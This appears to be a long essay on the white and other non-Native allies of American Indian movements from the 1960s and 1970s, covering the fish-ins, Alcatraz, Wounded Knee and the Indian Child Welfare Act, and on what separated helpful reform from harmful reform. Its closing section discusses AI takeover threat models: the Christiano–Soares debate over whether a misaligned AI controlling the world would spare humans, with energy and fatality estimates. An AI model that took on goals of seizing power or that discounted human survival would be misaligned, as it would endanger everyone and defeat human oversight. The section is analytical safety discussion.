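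The National Congress of American Indians lobbied against termination, and two white-led groups joined it: the Quaker American Friends Service Committee and the Indian Rights Association, which had spent its first decades trying to break up the tribes. Sol Tax, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago and a son of Jewish immigrants, opposed termination because the Holocaust had shown him where a state's plans for a minority could lead. In 1961 he organized a conference in Chicago, provided the venue and helped raise the money. He left the demands to the several hundred Indians who attended, and they wrote a statement that called for an end to termination, among other things. Some of the younger attendees founded the National Indian Youth Council soon afterward.

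### The fish-ins

In treaties of 1854 and 1855, the tribes around Puget Sound gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their "usual and accustomed grounds", including places outside their reservations. A century later the state of Washington began enforcing its own fishing rules at those places. In 1964 its courts closed the Nisqually River to Indians fishing off the reservation. Local Indians formed the Survival of American Indians Association and kept fishing in public protests they called fish-ins. In 1965 state and local officers raided Frank's Landing on the Nisqually, smashed boats, slashed nets, roughed up women and children, and arrested seven people.

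Indians had spent years going to court and to jail over fishing, with little result. Hank Adams, an Assiniboine-Sioux organizer, had noticed how much the Black civil rights movement gained from white supporters and sought some for his own cause. The historian Sherry Smith told Indian Country Today that Adams recruited the actor Marlon Brando after Brando suggested that Indians help with civil rights. Adams replied that Brando should come and help them instead. In March 1964 police arrested Brando and an Episcopal clergyman on the Puyallup River, but prosecutors brought no charges. The comedian Dick Gregory also fished with the protesters and was jailed for it.

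In an interview with OUPblog, Smith listed many other supporters, including Quakers, Episcopalians, the Black Panthers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. They supplied money, lawyers and extra people for demonstrations. White college students were useful because when the police were rough with them, their parents wanted to know why and newspapers paid attention.

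In 1970 the Justice Department sued Washington State on the tribes' behalf. Judge George Boldt ruled in February 1974 that the treaties entitled the tribes to catch up to half of the fish that passed their traditional fishing grounds. They had been catching only a few percent. The Supreme Court upheld most of the decision in 1979. The case rested on the treaties and the tribes' own evidence, but the publicity celebrities brought probably helped bring in the federal government, which could pay for a long case and was harder for the state to ignore.

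People who lived near the rivers were less sympathetic. Many white fishermen lost out if Indians caught more salmon, while Brando and the students lost nothing. Adams said that two white sport fishermen shot him in the stomach in January 1971, when he had fallen asleep in a truck while watching a friend's nets. He survived, and the police disputed his account.

### Equal treatment and treaty rights

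State officials could say they were enforcing the same fishing rules for everyone. Many white supporters would have accepted this argument in any other dispute, because they came from a movement that wanted the law to ignore race.

Equal treatment means that the government applies the same rules to all citizens. A treaty right belongs to the members of a tribe because the tribe bargained for it with the United States, usually by giving up land. They may do things their neighbors may not, such as fish in a closed season. An Indian who did so was breaking the law under the equal-treatment standard, but under the treaty, the state was breaking an agreement if it stopped him.

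Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer who had directed the National Congress of American Indians, thought Black Americans and Indians faced opposite problems. In Mays's summary of his argument, white Americans wanted Black people's labor but kept them out of white schools and neighborhoods, while they tried to absorb Indians to get their land. Integration could therefore be a victory for Black Americans and a threat to Indians, who had just seen Congress abolish tribes in the name of equal citizenship.

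This made it hard for Indians to decide whether to join the Poor People's Campaign, which Martin Luther King Jr. planned before his murder in April 1968. The campaign brought poor people of all races to Washington that spring. Carleton College's *Left wing social movements and Indigenous solidarity* (2025) quotes Tillie Walker, who urged Indians to join because "the poor know no color". But a group of Indians in the campaign, the Committee of 100, demanded "separate and equal communities" with their own political institutions. Civil rights lawyers had spent decades fighting segregation laws that promised Black people "separate but equal" facilities, so the committee's wording must have startled some of the other marchers.

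The two sides could still cooperate on specific grievances. In late May the Supreme Court ruled that Washington State could regulate treaty fishing for conservation, and marchers from several groups protested together at the Court. Joint action worked best when Indians had explained the issue first. Smith says that Brando made the effort to learn what a treaty right was, and that many well-meaning supporters never did.

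### Alcatraz, 1969–1971

On November 20, 1969, a group of mostly college students calling themselves Indians of All Tribes landed on Alcatraz, an island in San Francisco Bay whose federal prison had closed six years earlier. Many were children of families who had moved to the city under the Indian Bureau's relocation program. They wanted title to the island and a university and cultural center there. They offered to pay $24 in glass beads, the price for which Europeans had supposedly bought Manhattan.

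Alcatraz had no fresh water, so the occupiers depended on supplies from the mainland. On December 7 Joel Brooks and Rabbi Roger Herst of the American Jewish Congress arrived by boat with ten cases of food and blankets and a plastic Hanukkah menorah. They held a service with the occupiers for the fourth night of the holiday. Brooks told a reporter that Jews knew what it was to be "dispossessed of their land". Stella Leach, a nurse of Colville and Sioux descent, ran a free clinic on the island with seven volunteer doctors, six of them Jewish. These allies gave what the occupiers had asked for, but Weinman warns against assuming that relations were as good elsewhere.

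Students and radical groups also collected blankets, clothes and money, and wrote to officials in Washington. Zhan's *A Failed Vision of Brotherhood* studies the New Left, the mostly white student movement that opposed racism and the Vietnam War. Many of its members had worked in Black civil rights groups that later excluded whites, and Zhan finds that at Alcatraz they accepted a secondary role. One student asked permission for five classmates to visit and "observe". Don Jelinek, who later became the occupiers' lawyer, said that outsiders had no right to vote on Indians' decisions or criticize their leaders.

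Others used the Alcatraz occupation for their own purposes. Underground newspapers treated it as proof that revolution was coming, or as another argument against the war in Vietnam. A journalist who admitted knowing little about modern Indian life advised the occupiers to be more militant. At an antiwar march in San Francisco in April 1971, a scuffle broke out near the stage, and an Indian shouted, "you've taken our land now you want to take our culture." The organizers had wanted the Alcatraz Indians' support, but the march was mostly about Vietnam.

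The hippies were the other awkward allies. They admired Indians as spiritual people who lived close to nature, and some came looking for teachers. The Cree singer Buffy Sainte-Marie complained in 1967 that "the ones with the sweetest intentions are the worst soul suckers." Smith thinks this description is incomplete, because some hippies went on to learn about treaties and joined protests. The occupiers also used the stereotype, describing their island community in terms of Mother Earth when it helped them reach the public.

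Supporters gradually lost interest. In October 1970 a reader of a San Francisco underground newspaper wrote that the people on Alcatraz were suffering from a lack of supplies, and asked whether the stars of the counterculture really belonged to the people's revolution. One letter is not enough to establish how far donations had fallen, but when ten FBI agents and a larger force of armed marshals and guards retook the island on June 11, 1971, they found only fifteen people, five of them children.

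Some Ohlone people, whose ancestors had owned Alcatraz, wrote to President Richard Nixon to say that the occupiers did not represent them. Supporters on the mainland seem to have paid little attention. They were following Indian leaders, as they thought allies should, but had not asked which Indians had a claim to the island.

The occupiers never got title to the island, but Johnson dates the modern national movement from the occupation, partly because leaders of the American Indian Movement visited in the summer of 1970. Their organization, founded in Minneapolis in 1968, had until then dealt mostly with police abuse and discrimination in the city. At Alcatraz they saw that Indians could seize federal property, hold it for months and attract national attention.

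### Wounded Knee, 1973

They used this tactic twice more on a large scale. In November 1972 protesters took over the Bureau of Indian Affairs headquarters in Washington, after driving across the country to present a list of demands about treaties. On the third day the Black activist Stokely Carmichael came to offer support and said there could be no settlement until Indians had their land back.

On February 27, 1973, about 200 Oglala Lakota (a division of the Sioux) and members of the American Indian Movement occupied Wounded Knee, the site of the 1890 massacre. They accused Richard Wilson, who chaired the tribal government organized under the Indian Reorganization Act, of corruption and of abusing opponents. They also wanted the federal government to honor its treaties. The standoff with federal officers lasted 71 days, and two occupiers were killed.

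Some of the most surprising support came from Catholic, Episcopal and Methodist bodies, which gave the American Indian Movement thousands of dollars even though it had harshly criticized churches for what missionaries had done on reservations. Smith explains that churches had known Indian communities for generations and had been drawn into politics by the civil rights movement. Unlike in earlier missionary work, the churches now funded goals that Indians set.

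Allies still had to decide which Indians to support. Many Oglala, including elders and traditional chiefs, backed the occupation, but others backed Wilson, the elected tribal chairman. A church that gave money to the American Indian Movement was taking a side in a dispute within the tribe.

Black activists also went to Wounded Knee. The FBI turned away Angela Davis, but Ralph Abernathy, King's successor as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, visited the site. In the Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, the Reverend Curtis Burrell, who was of Choctaw descent, criticized civil rights leaders who had "rushed off to Wounded Knee". He wrote that King had demanded equal treatment under the Constitution, while the people at Wounded Knee denied that it had authority over them.

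Volunteer lawyers from around the country formed a committee to defend the hundreds of people the government had arrested. They could protect their clients' rights as citizens much more easily than the tribe's claim to be a nation. Russell Means and Dennis Banks, the best-known defendants, stood trial in St. Paul, Minnesota, for most of 1974. That September Judge Fred Nichol dismissed the charges because of the government's misconduct, and most of the other cases also ended without convictions. But another federal judge rejected the defense's argument that the Sioux treaty of 1868 left the United States no power to try the defendants. Wilson stayed in office, and the White House told the Sioux that the time for making treaties had ended in 1871.

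### Lawyers who stayed

Before Wounded Knee, some supporters had begun paying for less visible legal work. In 1970 the Ford Foundation gave money to California Indian Legal Services, which provided lawyers to poor Indians, for a project to take on important cases across the country. The project became the Native American Rights Fund, which moved to Boulder, Colorado, the next year. White lawyers, including its first director, David Getches, did much of its early work because few Indians had yet been able to go to law school. John Echohawk, a Pawnee lawyer who helped found it, has been its director since 1977.

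The fund's lawyers represented several of the tribes in Boldt's fishing case. The fund also provided lawyers to the Menominee of Wisconsin, who could not otherwise have afforded them. The tribe's termination in 1961 had been one of the most damaging. Ada Deer and other Menominee organized a movement to reverse it, and Congress restored the tribe's recognition in December 1973.

Foundation money was risky because a donor who disliked a case could stop paying. But it let Indian clients hire advocates who worked for them, as earlier reformers rarely had.

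### Counting children

The Association on American Indian Affairs, based in New York, was an older kind of reform group. It dated its founding to 1923 and had absorbed John Collier's American Indian Defense Association in the 1930s. But by 1974, most of its board members were Indian.

In the late 1960s it sent a lawyer, Bertram Hirsch, to North Dakota on behalf of the Spirit Lake Tribe, as Renick (2018) recounts, to help in a dispute over who should care for a child. The association then began asking how often welfare agencies took Indian children from their families. It surveyed states with large Indian populations in 1969 and again in 1974. Native American Rights Fund's *ICWA Legislative History* reprints a 1978 House report that relied heavily on the results:

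- Between 25% and 35% of all Indian children were living apart from their families in foster homes, adoptive homes or institutions.
- In Minnesota, one Indian child in eight was living in an adoptive home.
- In South Dakota, Indian children made up 7% of all children but 40% of those whose adoptions the state's welfare department had arranged since 1967–68.
- In 16 states surveyed in 1969, about 85% of Indian foster children were in non-Indian homes.

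The association's director, William Byler, presented many of these figures to senators in April 1974, after six or seven years of asking for a hearing. He described a North Dakota tribe in which physical abuse accounted for only 1% of removals (U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Indian Affairs, *Indian Child Welfare Program*, 1974). In the rest, officials relied on vague grounds such as neglect or deprivation. Social workers often assumed that parents who left a child with relatives had abandoned the child. Agencies rejected Indian foster parents because their houses lacked plumbing. Parents who asked for welfare payments had to deal with the same office that could take their children, and some signed away their rights under pressure.

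People who thought they were helping had carried out some of these removals. From 1958 to 1967 the Indian Bureau paid for an Indian Adoption Project run by the Child Welfare League of America, a respected charity, as Echo-Hawk explains in *In the Courts of the Conqueror*. Officials believed that Indian children would be better off with white families. The project had much in common with Pratt's outing system.

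The association's *Indian Child Welfare Statistical Survey* (1976) estimated the number of adopted children from the number of adoptions each year, so its figures need some care. In Alaska, for example, public agencies arranged about 59 adoptions of Native children a year. National data suggested that 49 of the children would be babies, who would each spend about 17 years in an adoptive home, and that the other ten would be older. This gave a total of 957 adopted children at any one time, or one in 30 Native children, compared with one in 135 non-Native children. The method assumes that the number of adoptions each year had been steady for 17 years. If it had risen recently, the total was too high, though the same error would affect the figures for both groups.

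The estimate that 25–35% of Indian children were separated from their families is the least certain. By the 1976 survey's figures, about 3% of Indian children in Arizona, 10% in South Dakota and 18% in Minnesota were in foster or adoptive homes. The survey left out informal placements, but there would have to have been a great many of them to explain the difference. The 25–35% estimate must have relied heavily on counting children in federal boarding schools, which housed about 34,500 in 1971, and it may still have been too high.

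The differences between Indian and other children are much better supported. In South Dakota, 45.5 of every 1,000 Indian children were in foster care, compared with 2 of every 1,000 other children. Where a state did not record foster children's race, the association assumed the state took Indian children only in proportion to their numbers, which probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Poverty may explain part of the difference, but the association's complaint was that agencies took children because their parents were poor.

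### The Indian Child Welfare Act

The association drafted a bill, which Senator James Abourezk of South Dakota introduced in August 1976. Tribal leaders, Indian social workers and parents had been telling Congress much the same thing, and Congress passed a version of it in 1978. The Indian Child Welfare Act changed how state courts handled such cases:

1. Tribal courts alone would normally decide cases about children who lived on their reservations.
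2. In other cases, the tribe had a right to take part and could ask the state court to transfer the case to a tribal court. Either parent could block the transfer.
3. Before breaking up a family, an agency had to show that it had made active efforts to keep it together.
4. A court could end a parent's rights only if evidence beyond a reasonable doubt showed that staying with the parent would probably cause the child serious harm.
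5. In an adoption, relatives came first, then other members of the tribe, then other Indian families, unless there was good reason to choose differently.

The association played a role here similar to that of the early Indian Rights Association. But the bill moved decisions about children to tribes and their courts, while the earlier reformers had usually moved decisions to Congress or federal officials.

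Opponents have attacked the law as racial discrimination because it treats Indian children differently from others. Its defenders reply that the law depends on membership in a tribe, a political community with its own relationship to the United States. This is the old disagreement between equal treatment and treaty rights. In June 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law 7 to 2, according to SCOTUSblog's *Haaland v. Brackeen*, but found that the challengers had no standing to contest its preferences for Indian families. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had not decided whether the law violated equal protection, SCOTUSblog also reported.

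On October 5, 2026, the Court declined to hear another challenge on that ground. *Supreme Court Declines Challenge to Indian Child Welfare Act* (Rickert, 2026) reports that this left in place Minnesota decisions that favored placing two Red Lake Nation children with their grandmother. Former foster parents had tried to join the case to prevent the placement. The Native American Rights Fund represented the children's mother (Pieklo, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to Indian Child Welfare Act*). The law remains in force, but a future case could raise the same question.

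### Who changed federal policy?

On July 8, 1970, while Indians were still holding Alcatraz, Nixon sent Congress a message rejecting termination. He asked Congress to let tribes take over federal programs without losing federal support, and to return Blue Lake to Taos Pueblo.

Indians had been making the first two demands for years. Clyde Warrior and Melvin Thom of the National Indian Youth Council had spent the 1960s arguing that Indians needed control over their own communities, and the Chicago conference had condemned termination in 1961. President Lyndon Johnson called for self-determination in March 1968, more than a year before the landing on Alcatraz. The occupation may have made Nixon's staff more eager to act, but federal policy was already moving toward self-determination.

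Two critiques by outsiders also reached the new administration. Alvin Josephy, a white historian, finished a report in February 1969 that blamed successive presidents for failing to reform the Indian Bureau. *Our Brother's Keeper*, edited by Edgar Cahn, appeared later that year. It pointed out that non-Indians had written nearly all the earlier studies of Indian affairs, and that officials kept making policy without Indians even after promising to consult them. These writers gave the White House a detailed case for ideas that Indians had already put forward.

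Taos Pueblo had been trying to get back Blue Lake, a sacred site, since the government put it in a national forest in 1906. In 1926 the pueblo gave up a payment in the hope of getting the lake instead, but received neither. The Indian Claims Commission decided in 1965 that the government had taken the land unjustly. In 1968 the House voted unanimously to return it, but the bill died in a Senate subcommittee, as an earlier one had in 1966.

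Nixon's support changed that. Senator Fred Harris of Oklahoma, a Democrat, led the effort on the Senate floor, with help from his wife, LaDonna Harris, a Comanche activist. In December 1970 the Senate overrode the objections of Clinton Anderson, New Mexico's senior senator, and Congress returned 48,000 acres. Allies probably made more difference here than in any other part of Nixon's program, because they could remove the one remaining obstacle. They were also asking for exactly what Taos wanted.

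Congress took until January 1975 to pass the Self-Determination Act, which let tribes run federal services under contract. By then Indians held some of the positions from which white reformers had once spoken for them. Forrest Gerard, a Blackfeet member of the Senate committee's staff, did much of the work on the bill and helped persuade the committee's chairman, Henry Jackson of Washington, to support it, though Jackson had earlier supported termination.

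## What separated help from harm

The people who helped Taos Pueblo recover Blue Lake and the people who promoted allotment both believed they were acting for Indians' good. The Blue Lake campaign got 48,000 acres returned, while the allotment campaign helped Congress take most of the land the tribes had left. The table shows what else differed among the seven cases.

| Case | What reformers asked for | Did the people concerned agree? | With or against settlers' appetite for land | Reformers' power | Result |
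|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee removal, 1829–38 | That the government keep its treaties | Most did | Against | Petitions and allies in Congress | Removal; thousands died |
| Aborigines' Protection Society, 1837–1909 | Control from London, later protectorates | Some rulers did | Often against, though it accepted colonization | Letters and contacts in London | Little in self-governing colonies, more where Britain ruled directly |
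| Protection in Australia, 1838–1951 | Official protectors, later better officials | Rarely | Against at first, later mostly with | Protectors held office; later groups lobbied | Control of families and work; protest stopped one expedition |
| Boarding schools, from the 1870s | Compulsory schooling, often far from home | Some parents did; many refused | With, indirectly | Reformers ran schools and the Indian Bureau | Lost languages; more than 3,100 known deaths |
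| Indian Rights Association, from 1882 | Allotment, citizenship and honest dealing | Many tribes objected to allotment | With on allotment, against on fraud | A lobbyist and access to presidents | About 90 million acres lost; some cases and better prices won |
| Collier and fellow reformers, 1922–45 | An end to allotment; smaller Navajo herds | Pueblos did in 1922; tribes split in 1934; most Navajos opposed losing their herds | Mostly against | Lobbying, then the commissioner's office | Allotment ended; Navajos lost half their sheep |
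| Red Power allies, 1964–78 | Treaty rights and self-determination | Mostly, though some tribes were divided | Against | Money, lawyers and publicity | Fishing rights, Blue Lake, the Indian Child Welfare Act |

The seven cases can show where an explanation fails, but they are too few to prove one, and they overlap, since the Indian Rights Association had a part in at least three of them.

### Consent

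Reformers did best when they asked for what the people concerned were already asking for, as they did over the Bursum Bill, the Tswana chiefs' tour and the Indian Child Welfare Act. Allotment, compulsory boarding schools and the reduction of the Navajo herds all went ahead over strong objections. This comparison is somewhat circular, because it is easier to call a policy helpful if people wanted it. But people lost land through allotment and children died because of the schools, whatever anyone had thought of those policies beforehand.

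Asking Indigenous people would also have corrected some of the reformers' mistakes. Reformers thought Indians were poor because they had no private property. *Allotment and Assimilation* (Crepelle, 2025) quotes the Cherokee chief D. W. Bushyhead, who called this belief entirely wrong and said no people were "more jealous of the personal right to property than Indians." Crepelle adds that all tribes recognized some private rights in land and that many had long been farmers.

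Senator Dawes saw no need to ask Indians what they wanted. In an 1887 speech reprinted by Teaching American History, he told the Lake Mohonk conference that the Indian "cannot choose for himself". He also admitted that the reformers had given Indians the duties of citizens without the Indians knowing it.

People could also agree to something they did not want. When David Jerome's commission came to the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches in 1892, all three tribes opposed selling their surplus land. Jerome reminded them that their treaty payments would end in 1898 and warned of a bleak future if they refused. According to Crepelle, the Comanche leader Quanah Parker saw that the sale was coming, hired a lawyer and got the price raised by $500,000. He then endorsed the agreement, but we can infer from this only that he preferred a better price to a worse one.

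The campaign against Cherokee removal fits this explanation worst. The reformers planned it with the Cherokees' principal chief, and most Cherokees supported its goal. Their consent helped make sure it was the right demand, but the campaign failed because the reformers didn't have the votes.

The protests over Arnhem Land are another kind of exception. The protesters didn't consult the Yolngu before demanding that the government call off the expedition, but they could safely assume that the Yolngu didn't want to be shot. Reformers went wrong when they were equally confident about how Indigenous people should live.

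### Settlers' interests

Votes usually depended on what settlers wanted. Crepelle describes how allotment appealed to both westerners who wanted land and easterners who wanted to help Indians. In 1886 a member of Congress recommended it by citing the support of "the Indian rights associations throughout the country". The reformers' approval let people who wanted the land call the policy humane. When reformers opposed settlers, as they did over Cherokee removal and the Taranaki purchase, they usually lost or only won a delay.

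Not all white people had the same interests, though. According to Crepelle, cattlemen who leased pasture from the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches helped the Indian Rights Association pay for Lone Wolf's lawsuit, which failed. The cattlemen stood to lose their leases if settlers got the land.

Collier's career is the hardest to explain in this way. He got Congress to end allotment although ranchers and lumbermen fought his bill. It helped that settlers already held most of the Indian land they wanted. But his most harmful act, cutting the Navajo herds, had little to do with settlers, because he did it mainly to save the soil.

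### Distance from the frontier

People who lived far from the frontier had less to gain from Indigenous land, so they gave up less by sympathizing with Indigenous peoples. In 1868 James Cavanaugh, who represented Montana in the House, told a member from Massachusetts that he liked Indians better dead than living. Cavanaugh thought New Englanders were naive to believe that Indians could assimilate. The votes on removal in 1830 and on the allotment bill of 1880 also divided partly by region.

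The Indian Rights Association is the worst fit. It worked from Philadelphia and had nothing to gain from Sioux land, but it wanted to open that land to settlers. By contrast, one of the harshest critics of allotment was a western senator, Henry Teller of Colorado, who said that an allotment bill would "despoil the Indians of their lands and make them vagabonds". As secretary of the interior, Teller had set up courts to punish Indians for practicing tribal customs, but he had a better idea than the association of what would happen to the land.

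Crepelle blames much of the reformers' error on ignorance, writing that most of them had never met an Indian, much less visited a reservation. That claim is too sweeping for their leaders. Herbert Welsh toured reservations and Alice Fletcher lived among Indians whose land she was dividing, and both still believed in allotment.

### Advising power and holding it

As a lobbyist, Collier could help to stop a bill. He did more harm as commissioner because he could order people to give up their sheep. Australia's protectors could also force their mistakes on people who disagreed, and so could Thomas Jefferson Morgan when he ran the Indian Bureau.

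But holding office also let reformers do a great deal of good. Arthur Gordon stopped sales of Fijian land as governor, and Collier stopped most sales of allotments as commissioner.

The Indian Rights Association again fits this pattern worst. It never held office, yet it supported allotment, the policy that took the most land from the tribes. It didn't need authority of its own because it had an ally in Senator Henry Dawes, who sponsored the allotment law in Congress.

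It may matter more whether the people affected could dismiss the reformer. The Menominee could have found other lawyers if the Native American Rights Fund had served them badly. The Navajos could not replace Collier, and the Sioux could not stop Welsh from speaking about their land in Washington. This would explain why both officials and advisers did harm. But most examples of reformers whom Indians could dismiss come from the 1960s and 1970s, when Indians also had more votes and better access to the courts. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better allies and how much from Indians' own greater power.

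### Did people at the time know better?

Historians disagree about what the reformers' protests mean. Henry Reynolds argues that some settlers in Australia questioned the morality of colonization from the beginning. *With Good Intentions* (Haig-Brown and Nock, 2006) collects similar evidence from Canada to answer the claim that Canadians at the time thought they were doing the right thing.

One example is E. F. Wilson, a missionary who spent about twenty years as principal of two residential schools. Disappointed with the results, he traveled to the Cherokees and other Indian nations in the United States, read critics of US policy such as Helen Hunt Jackson, and changed many of his views. By 1891, only a year after the first school at Kamloops in British Columbia was built, he was describing the schools' shortcomings in a journal that educators across Canada could read.

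Haig-Brown and Nock concede that such critics rarely gave up the aim of "Christianizing and civilizing" Indigenous people, and that those in power mostly ignored them. Reviewing the book, Binnema (2006) objects that good intentions did not set these critics apart, because some of the most tragic policies also came from people who meant well. Binnema adds that a person could reject the racial theories of the time and still look down on Aboriginal societies for other reasons. Pratt did both. The critics therefore show that it was possible to know better at the time, but they are not evidence that most people did.

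Other historians have studied how humanitarian ideas supported settler rule. Wolfe counted assimilation as a form of elimination and added that settlers build a new society on the land they take. On this view, reformers could serve settler rule without wishing Indigenous people any harm.

In *Colonization and humanitarianism*, Alan Lester and Fae Dussart trace protection back to the Caribbean in the 1820s, when Britain appointed Protectors of Slaves to improve the treatment of people who remained enslaved. Officials later took this approach to Australia, New Zealand and southern Africa, where they tried to protect Indigenous people while hundreds of thousands of Britons moved onto their land.

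Nettelbeck's *Indigenous Rights and Colonial Subjecthood* examines how protection worked as law. Protectors of Aborigines were magistrates who had to secure the protection of British law for Aboriginal people and also make them obey it. Many officials thought that enforcing obedience, by punishment if necessary, would lead to protection. This helps explain how an office meant to restrain settlers became one that controlled Aboriginal people. Nettelbeck finds that the language of civil rights had almost disappeared from protection policy by the early twentieth century.

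The two groups of historians are mostly answering different questions, and both can be right. Thomas Clode, the South Australian police inspector, saw in 1910 that taking children was wrong, and he was himself a sub-protector in the system that took them. The historians disagree more seriously over whether such objections could change anything. Wolfe's theory explains allotment well, but it explains the return of Blue Lake less well. One could reply that the return still fits the theory because Congress kept the final say over Indian land. But if both taking land and giving it back count as elimination, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

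### Were the reformers part of the government?

Reid argues that historians have too often treated reformers as either outside critics or government officials. He describes the three leading organizations as "infrastructural components of empire" that used volunteers and donated money to do work governments needed. The Aborigines' Protection Society got British voters interested in colonial affairs, the Indian Rights Association gathered facts about reservations, and the Association for the Protection of Native Races defended Australian governments' reputations.

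Irrigation on the Navajo reservation is one of his best examples. Welsh visited in 1885 and reported that the country badly needed water. The government spent $12,000 on ditches in 1888, and the next year its own agent called them useless. Congress provided another $40,000 in 1893. In 1894 a new agent asked for help from the Indian Rights Association, which sent Charles Meserve, the president of Shaw University. He reported that the government could easily irrigate 100,000 acres, and Congress added $25,000. The association was helping to run a reservation at its donors' expense, but its help was not worth much. By 1940 the project watered a little over 700 acres, less than 1% of Meserve's estimate.

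The Australian association was sometimes more helpful to governments than they could reasonably have expected. In August 1912 its secretary, Lefroy, publicly condemned the "awful wrongs" that white men had done to Aboriginal people. When a federal minister asked him for evidence, he said that he had been speaking of the past and that he had always given the federal government "unstinted praise".

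Reid's argument is weaker where the groups obstructed policy. The Indian Rights Association helped defeat the Sioux land agreement of 1882, and in 1887 its advice led President Cleveland to drop the removals in western Oklahoma. Reid replies that Cleveland was not giving in to pressure, because he had asked for the association's report himself. That is true, but Congress and the Indian Bureau wanted the removals, so the association obstructed other parts of the government by helping the president.

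Reid also points out that even after the Australian association denounced the inquiry into the Coniston killings, it asked only for better administration. The *Lone Wolf* case is harder for him to explain. If the American association's lawyer had won, Congress could no longer have overridden treaties to take land. Senator Matthew Quay called the ruling "the Dred Scott decision No. 2", after the 1857 case in which the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. The American association later welcomed its defeat, but a group that only wanted to strengthen the government would not have joined the case.

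Reid's choice of organizations probably affects his result. He left out groups that were short-lived or closer to mission societies, including Thomas Bland's National Indian Defense Association, which had fought allotment. Groups that got along with officials had better access to them, which may have attracted donors and helped those groups last. If so, a study of long-lived groups will make cooperation look more typical than it was.

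He also goes too far when he calls the London society "an essential component of imperial infrastructure", since he grants that it had limited effect on policy. The US government had more than 3,900 field agents on reservations by 1897 and could have managed without a few volunteers. The evidence shows only that these groups were often useful to governments.

### What would have happened anyway

It is hard to tell what would have happened without the reformers, because so much else was changing. Indigenous people, including the Cherokees and the Pueblos, were resisting and organizing for themselves.

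The value of land changed too. Demand for cotton land increased the pressure on the Cherokees, while American farmland had been losing value for more than a decade when Congress ended allotment in 1934. New governments also reversed their predecessors' decisions, as in western Oklahoma and Fiji. Collier became commissioner only because Roosevelt won the presidency.

The best evidence comes from short periods in which little else changed, such as the few weeks in September 1933 when Australia's government gave up the expedition to Arnhem Land. Effects over decades are much harder to trace. Nobody can say how much land the tribes would have kept by 1934 if Dawes had left the consent clause in the bill.

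Whether the reformers helped or harmed also depends on which alternative we compare them with. Cavanaugh told the House that he believed in a policy "that exterminates the Indians". Pratt and Dawes look like rescuers next to that, and they saw themselves that way. But allotment looks much worse when compared with Bland's plan to give the tribes title to their reservations. Congress had both kinds of proposal before it in these years, so reformers can't defend allotment merely by saying it was better than extermination.

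The surviving records make reformers look more important than they were, for good and ill. Lester and Dussart describe humanitarian work as a chain that runs from donors, through the missionaries or officials who act for them, to the people they mean to help. Most of the documents, such as societies' annual reports and officials' letters, come from the donors' end, and far fewer record how Indigenous people used, ignored or resisted the help. Reid's comparison does not cover Indigenous organizations such as the Society of American Indians, although many of them had continuing relations with the three groups he studied.

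## Whether a little care for humans in AI systems would be enough

The reformers were a minority inside a more powerful society. If AI systems came to hold most of the world's power, humans might have a similar minority on their side. Some systems among many might care about people, or a single system might care about them slightly, as one small part of its goals. Slight care would matter most if a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended) took control of everything. That care might then determine whether anyone survived and how they lived.

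### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, argued about this online in 2023 with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano was no optimist, since he thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he objected to Soares's near certainty that it would kill everyone. His argument went roughly like this:

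1. Call a mind "kind" if it uses some of its resources to help weaker creatures that already exist get what they want.
2. Humans are kind in this sense. Together they spend well over a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures.
3. Human preferences are numerous and messy. If an AI's preferences are too, there are many chances for at least a trillionth of them to be kind.
4. Training would put almost no pressure on an AI to lose a preference that costs it so little.
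5. Killing everyone would gain an AI very little, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Even a tiny amount of kindness could outweigh that.

Humans are the only minds of this sort anyone has observed, and Christiano thought it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans. AIs also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for at least appearing kind.

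Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favors and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that kindness was probably less of a fluke if it had ten separate causes than if it had one. He found it more persuasive to object that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were very clever, while developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness lowered a system's score in training, enough training would remove it.

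People spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so the comparison with humans is less comforting than it first appears. Christiano accepted that people kill cows to get something else they want. His argument therefore applies only to creatures when sparing them requires giving up very little.

### What a trillionth would buy

The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. A trillionth of that is 380 terawatts, about 19 times as much energy as people now use. That is still far less than the sunlight Earth receives, and nearly all life on Earth depends on sunlight.

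| Use | Terawatts | Trillionths of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping eight billion human bodies running, at 100 watts each | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| All human energy use today | about 20 | 0.05 |
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 380 | 1 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | about 170,000 | about 450 |

If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and gave people a trillionth of the energy, they could run a rich civilization indoors, but the oceans would freeze. Leaving Earth as it is would take about 450 times as much energy.

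The figures for human bodies and for Earth's share come from Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who thought that AIs would leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System has so many other resources. He compared Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and pointed out that Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI could easily spare the resources to keep people alive if it wanted to, so his dispute with Christiano is about whether it would want to.

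Keeping humans alive looks likely to take an even smaller share of resources from an AI that planned to spread to other stars, since the Sun would be a tiny part of what it eventually controlled. The main effect would be delay. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month. Even preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads (computer copies of their brains) might take a trillionth. Christiano also thought this difference was important, and that nobody would have to die if a billionth of an AI's resources went to humans.

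### Soares's reply

Soares conceded that a trillionth might be enough if the AI used it in exactly the right way. But he thought that an AI could "satisfy the preferences" of weaker creatures in many ways, most of them bad for the creatures. It might grant every wish literally, so that only the most careful people survived. He also asked whether an AI that tried to give a baby what the baby wanted would let the baby grow up.

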